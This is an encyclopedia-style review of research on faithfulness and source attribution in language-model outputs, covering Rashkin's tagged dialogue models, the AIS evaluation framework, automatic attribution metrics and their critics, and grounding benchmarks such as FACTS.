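Whether a machine wrote an article is some evidence of its accuracy. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 through the AI detector Pangram, which flagged about 9% as wholly or partly machine-written. Of the articles it labelled AI-generated, 41% contained hallucinated claims, about eight times the rate in those it labelled human. Small local papers used AI more than large national ones, so less editing may explain some of the difference. The audit found no hallucinated claims in the other 59%, so a flag is a reason to check an article but not enough to call it false.

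### Media literacy in the thesis

Neither fake-news paper is a chapter of Rashkin's thesis, but she returns to the subject on the last page of its text. She hopes that models that reason better about a writer's intent could improve media literacy by detecting biased language and the subtle persuasion in propaganda and unreliable news. She had earlier suggested using the connotation frames to build interactive tools for readers. Such a tool would show readers how a sentence favours one side, even when the sentence is true.

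## Research on faithfulness and attribution

Suppose a web page misprints the year of George Harrison's first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as 1986 instead of 1968. A chatbot that relies on this page and repeats the error is faithful, because its false reply contains only what the source supports. Giving the correct year would count as a hallucination, which in this research means content that the supplied source doesn't support. Attribution also requires the chatbot to identify its source, so that a reader can check the reply against the page. Most of Rashkin's work at Google doesn't address whether the source is right.

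### Tags for faithful replies

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, a system should draw its replies from a supplied text. For their 2021 paper on the subject, Rashkin and colleagues used Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which one person, the "wizard", could consult Wikipedia while chatting with an "apprentice". The wizards marked the passage behind each reply, but they also chatted about themselves. Of the 73,571 replies in the training data, 44% were in the first person. Only 23% were entailed by the marked passage, meaning that the reply had to be true if the passage was. (That figure is a classifier's estimate, not a human judgement.)

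A model trained on such replies learns to invent a personal life as well as to pass on facts. Keeping only the well-supported replies would have discarded most of the data, so the team instead put three tags in front of the model's input. The first showed whether the reply used words like "I" or "my". The second showed whether the share of the reply's words that also appeared in the passage was high, medium or low. The third showed whether the classifier had labeled the reply as entailed by the passage.

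During training, the tags described the reply the wizard had written. The model received them with the conversation and the passage, so it could learn which kind of reply went with which tags. When the model generated its own replies, the team always set the tags to no first person, high overlap and entailed. They also tried resampling, in which the model generates up to ten replies, stopping if one passes all three checks.

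Three people rated each of 100 replies per version from 1 to 5. These are the averages for T5, a language model from Google:

| Version of T5 | Faithfulness | Objectivity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.66 | 2.82 | 4.84 |
| Resampling only | 4.14 | 3.82 | 4.77 |
| Tags only | 4.64 | 4.53 | 4.66 |
| Tags and resampling | 4.42 | 4.30 | 4.82 |

The tags raised faithfulness by almost one point and lowered relevance by 0.18. An earlier system, trained on many dialogue tasks without tags, had already scored 4.37 for faithfulness, so the advantage over the best alternative was smaller than it appears in the table.

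The sample replies illustrate the loss of relevance. When someone remarked that they lacked the balance even for a bicycle, a tagged version of GPT-2 replied that people also use unicycles for something like mountain biking. The reply was faithful to the passage but odd. The tags also did not prevent plain mistakes. Asked whether George Foreman had invented the grill he promoted, GPT-2 answered yes with and without tags, although the passage credited Michael Boehm.

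In an impact statement, the team warned that such a model could do harm if given unreliable sources, and advised others to check their sources for reliability and bias. A more faithful chatbot would more consistently repeat errors in its sources, such as the misprinted 1986.

### Attributable to Identified Sources

Research teams had been measuring hallucination with different definitions and instructions, which made their results hard to compare. Rashkin and colleagues proposed AIS as a common test. A sentence passes if it meets four conditions:

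1. The system supplies a source with the sentence, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia. The team calls this P.
2. A reader who knows the conversation so far can tell what the sentence means.
3. Its explicature, a paraphrase that states in full what the sentence means in its context, is a statement that makes sense by itself. Questions and commands do not qualify.
4. A typical reader would accept "According to P, s", where s is the explicature.

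The team's main example is a conversation about George Harrison. An earlier system response gives his first solo album as *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. The user asks how old he was at the time, and the system's reply is "he was 25 years old". The explicature is "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released." Replacing "he" with his name would not be enough, because the sentence would still leave out when he was 25.

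P is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date. He turned 25 in February 1968 and the album came out before his next birthday, so the reply passes even though his age isn't in the paragraph. If P were the page with the misprint, a reply of 43 would pass instead of 25.

How much a reader may add to the source is a matter of judgement. In another of the team's examples, the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the question is whether this supports a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. Annotators differ in what they know, so the "typical reader" in the definition is an idealisation.

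### The annotation study

To find out whether people could apply the test, the team trained nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, India, none of whom had a background in linguistics. Five of them rated each item, and the majority decided. They first judged whether the output made sense on its own, without seeing the source, because a source can help a reader guess what an unclear sentence means. If it did, they then read the source and passed the output only if the source supported every detail.

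The study covered four datasets, with 200 outputs from each system. The percentages below are shares of the outputs that made sense:

| Dataset | Task | Highest-scoring system | Human-written references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Reply in a chat | 92.4% | 15.6% |
| QReCC | Answer questions in a conversation | 87.9% | 87.8% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Summarise a news article | 99.4% | 54.1% |
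| ToTTo | Describe part of a table | 88.6% | 91.0% |

The T5 model with tags and resampling scored highest on Wizard of Wikipedia, while plain T5 scored 39.8%. People scored only 15.6%, but nobody had asked the wizards to stick to their sources. The dataset's creators wanted conversations that were engaging as well as informative, and let the wizards decide how to use the passages. One wizard, asked about Kentucky, mentioned that their parents came from there, which may well be true but which no encyclopedia article could support. The low score therefore points to a problem with using these conversations to train a faithful chatbot, but it is little evidence that the wizards were dishonest.

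The news summaries came from highlights that journalists had written to accompany their articles. Some contained facts that were not in the article, such as Blackpool being bottom of their football league. The 99.4% came from a system that made its summaries by copying sentences from the article.

Annotators agreed well with each other on whether a source supported an output, with Krippendorff's alphas of 0.69 to 0.79. They agreed less with two of the paper's co-authors, who acted as experts and rated 50 examples from each of two datasets. The alphas between annotators and experts on the same question were 0.54 for QReCC and 0.61 for the news summaries. The two groups agreed no better than chance on whether a summary made sense by itself, with an alpha of −0.04.

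The experts were usually stricter than the annotators. In one case, the annotators accepted a reply about John Mayer whose source referred only to "mayer", but the experts rejected it. Training the annotators together may have made them consistently lenient, so their agreement is better evidence that AIS can rank systems than that any particular percentage is right.

The team chose not to assess the quality of the source or the truth of the statement. They regarded support from a known source as necessary for a good text but not sufficient, and expected others to measure source quality separately. This kept the annotators' job manageable, since they only had to compare two texts and not check facts elsewhere. It also means a system can score 100% while relying on a page full of errors.

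### Automatic metrics

Even after practice, the annotators needed about 73 seconds to rate a chat reply and more than four minutes to rate a summary. An automatic metric would be a much faster alternative if it measured the same thing. To test this, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues built BEGIN, a benchmark of 12,288 replies by four chatbots, each trained on three sets of conversations, and described it in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (2021). Human annotators labelled 23.5% of the replies fully attributable and 70.1% not attributable. The other 6.4% were generic, like "I don't know about that". The model with tags had the lowest unattributable share of the four, at 30.8%, but this was still much worse than the result on Wizard of Wikipedia. This may be partly because BEGIN's other two datasets have much longer sources.

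The team then tried eight automatic metrics on these replies. Some counted shared words, others compared meanings numerically, and one generated questions from the reply and looked for the answers in the source. Wording affected the scores from all eight. On average, they scored unsupported replies that copied phrases from the source higher than supported replies that paraphrased it.

When sources were longer than 200 words, supported replies also got nearly the same scores as unsupported ones. Entailment classifiers choosing among the three labels reached an F1 score of at most 46 out of 100. These results cast some doubt on the tags from the 2021 dialogue paper, two of which relied on word overlap and an entailment classifier. The human ratings in that paper are much better evidence that the tags worked.

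In 2024 Chawla and colleagues ran into the same weakness when they used metrics to improve a chatbot. They wanted replies that were supported by a source and also fitted what the other person had just said, which they called specificity. Either is easy to achieve alone, because a chatbot can get a perfect attribution score by copying its source, or fit its replies to the conversation by ignoring the source.

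Their system, PLEDGE, first writes a plan for the reply, such as a list of keywords or a set of style features. An editing program then revises the plan, and the chatbot writes its reply from the result. The editor had learned from the plans of training replies that automatic metrics ranked in the top and bottom 30%. To combine attribution a and specificity s, the team used the harmonic mean, 2as/(a + s), which is low if either score is low:

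| Type of plan | Automatic, no edits | Automatic, nine edits | Human, no edits | Human, nine edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.455 | 0.479 | 0.822 | 0.811 |
| Style features | 0.466 | 0.490 | 0.787 | 0.787 |
| Both | 0.456 | 0.481 | 0.792 | 0.776 |

Editing improved every automatic score but none of the human ones. The edited replies tended to be shorter and blander, which raised their specificity scores because that metric favours common phrases. The human scores show that the automatic gains meant little to readers, but the declines are too small, and the sample of 100 examples too limited, to show that editing made the replies worse.

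Human raters also compared PLEDGE with the 2021 model with tags, which scored highest for attribution (0.907) and lowest for specificity (0.718). Plain T5 scored 0.880 for attribution and 0.761 for specificity. Its attribution score was more than twice the 39.8% it had received in the AIS study, but the two studies measured different things. Chawla's raters judged only the world knowledge in a reply, so a personal remark did not necessarily count against it. The team also had the models search for the most probable reply instead of choosing words partly at random, which the team found improved attribution.

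### Later use of AIS

By 2026 AIS had become a standard reference for checking text against sources, and the survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) presents it as a framework for this. Researchers often use an automatic version, AutoAIS, which replaces the annotators with an entailment classifier. The classifier reads the cited passages as one text and scores a statement 1 if it follows from them and 0 if it does not. *LAQuer* (2025) uses AutoAIS to evaluate attribution to specific parts of a source. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) also uses it, but switches to GPT-4o when the sources are too long for the classifier.

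In *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) took their definition of context attribution from Rashkin's article and trained small models to find the sentences that support a given answer. On questions that require combining several sentences, their model with about a billion parameters reached an F1 score of 78.2, compared with 52.5 for a model 70 times its size that had not been trained for the task. In a user study, people who saw the supporting sentences checked answers faster and more accurately.

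Automatic scoring of attribution remains unreliable across datasets. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) measured how often each of eight scorers ranked a supported answer above an unsupported one, where guessing would give 0.5. One entailment classifier scored 0.90 on short factual answers but 0.53 on a set of long ones. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, scored 0.91 on the same long answers.

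Length alone does not explain this, since the classifier was the best scorer on another set of long answers. MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against sources, was steadier, scoring 0.88 and 0.85 on the two sets where the classifier had varied so much. Using an LLM as the judge avoided the worst failures, but it cost about 100 times as much and was not always the most accurate. So anyone using an automatic score still needs some human ratings of the kind of text they want to evaluate.

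### Criticism of the yes/no judgement

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, object that support is only part of what makes a good citation. In their example, an answer about inertia cites a science-fiction film script. The script supports the statement, so the citation passes a test that checks only for support, even if the system had also found a physics book and should have cited that. A source that supports half of a statement fails the same test, though it may be the best one available and still useful to a reader. Some sentences, such as one that repeats the user's question, need no citation.

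They also point out that one common automatic evaluation checks each sentence separately, without identifying what a word like "it" refers to. This omits the explicature, a central part of Rashkin's definition.

Xu and colleagues had people rate citations from 1 to 5, taking credibility and redundancy into account. For single statements, the correlation with these ratings was 0.41 for AutoAIS and 0.73 for their own metric, where 1 is a perfect match. The comparison favours their metric because they designed it for the raters' criteria and ran it on a more powerful model. The objection is still fair for search tools, where the choice of source matters a lot. Rashkin and colleagues had themselves noted that some uses would need finer distinctions than yes or no.

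A source may support a statement without having played any part in producing it, because a model can answer from memory and then find a passage that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found that up to 57% of citations were not the real basis for the statement. They use "faithfulness" to mean actual reliance on a source, which is narrower than Rashkin's meaning. AIS cannot detect these cases because it compares a finished text with its source. This hardly matters to a reader who only wants to verify a claim, but it matters more to someone who wants to know whether the model will follow its sources when they contradict what it learned in training.

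### Recent models on tests of grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark applies a similar test to long answers. Google DeepMind (2024) released the first version with 1,719 examples, each containing a document, a request and an instruction to use only that document. A reply fails if it contains a single unsupported claim or avoids the request. Without the second rule, a vague reply could score well by claiming almost nothing. Three of Rashkin's co-authors on the AIS article, Das, Tomar and Slav Petrov, worked on the updated version, though she is not among its authors.

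*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) includes a test of how closely models' answers keep to a given document. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9% and GPT-5 with 69.6%. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, although it was well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at answering questions from memory and with a search engine. A model can therefore get better at answering questions without keeping more closely to a document.

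Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge the replies, and they make many mistakes. On 320 replies that people had also rated, they were right 76% and 72% of the time. Always answering "supported" would have been more accurate, because about 79% of the replies were supported. The team chose these judges because they balanced performance on supported and unsupported replies better than the alternatives did, but their F1 scores for spotting unsupported replies were only 46 and 50 out of 100. Differences of a few points between models on this benchmark therefore mean little.

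Models did better on another test. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 6.7%, although it failed about a quarter of the FACTS examples. The two tests use different material and judges, and FACTS also counts evasive replies as failures, so neither figure is a general rate of hallucination. Newer models have since replaced most of those on both lists.
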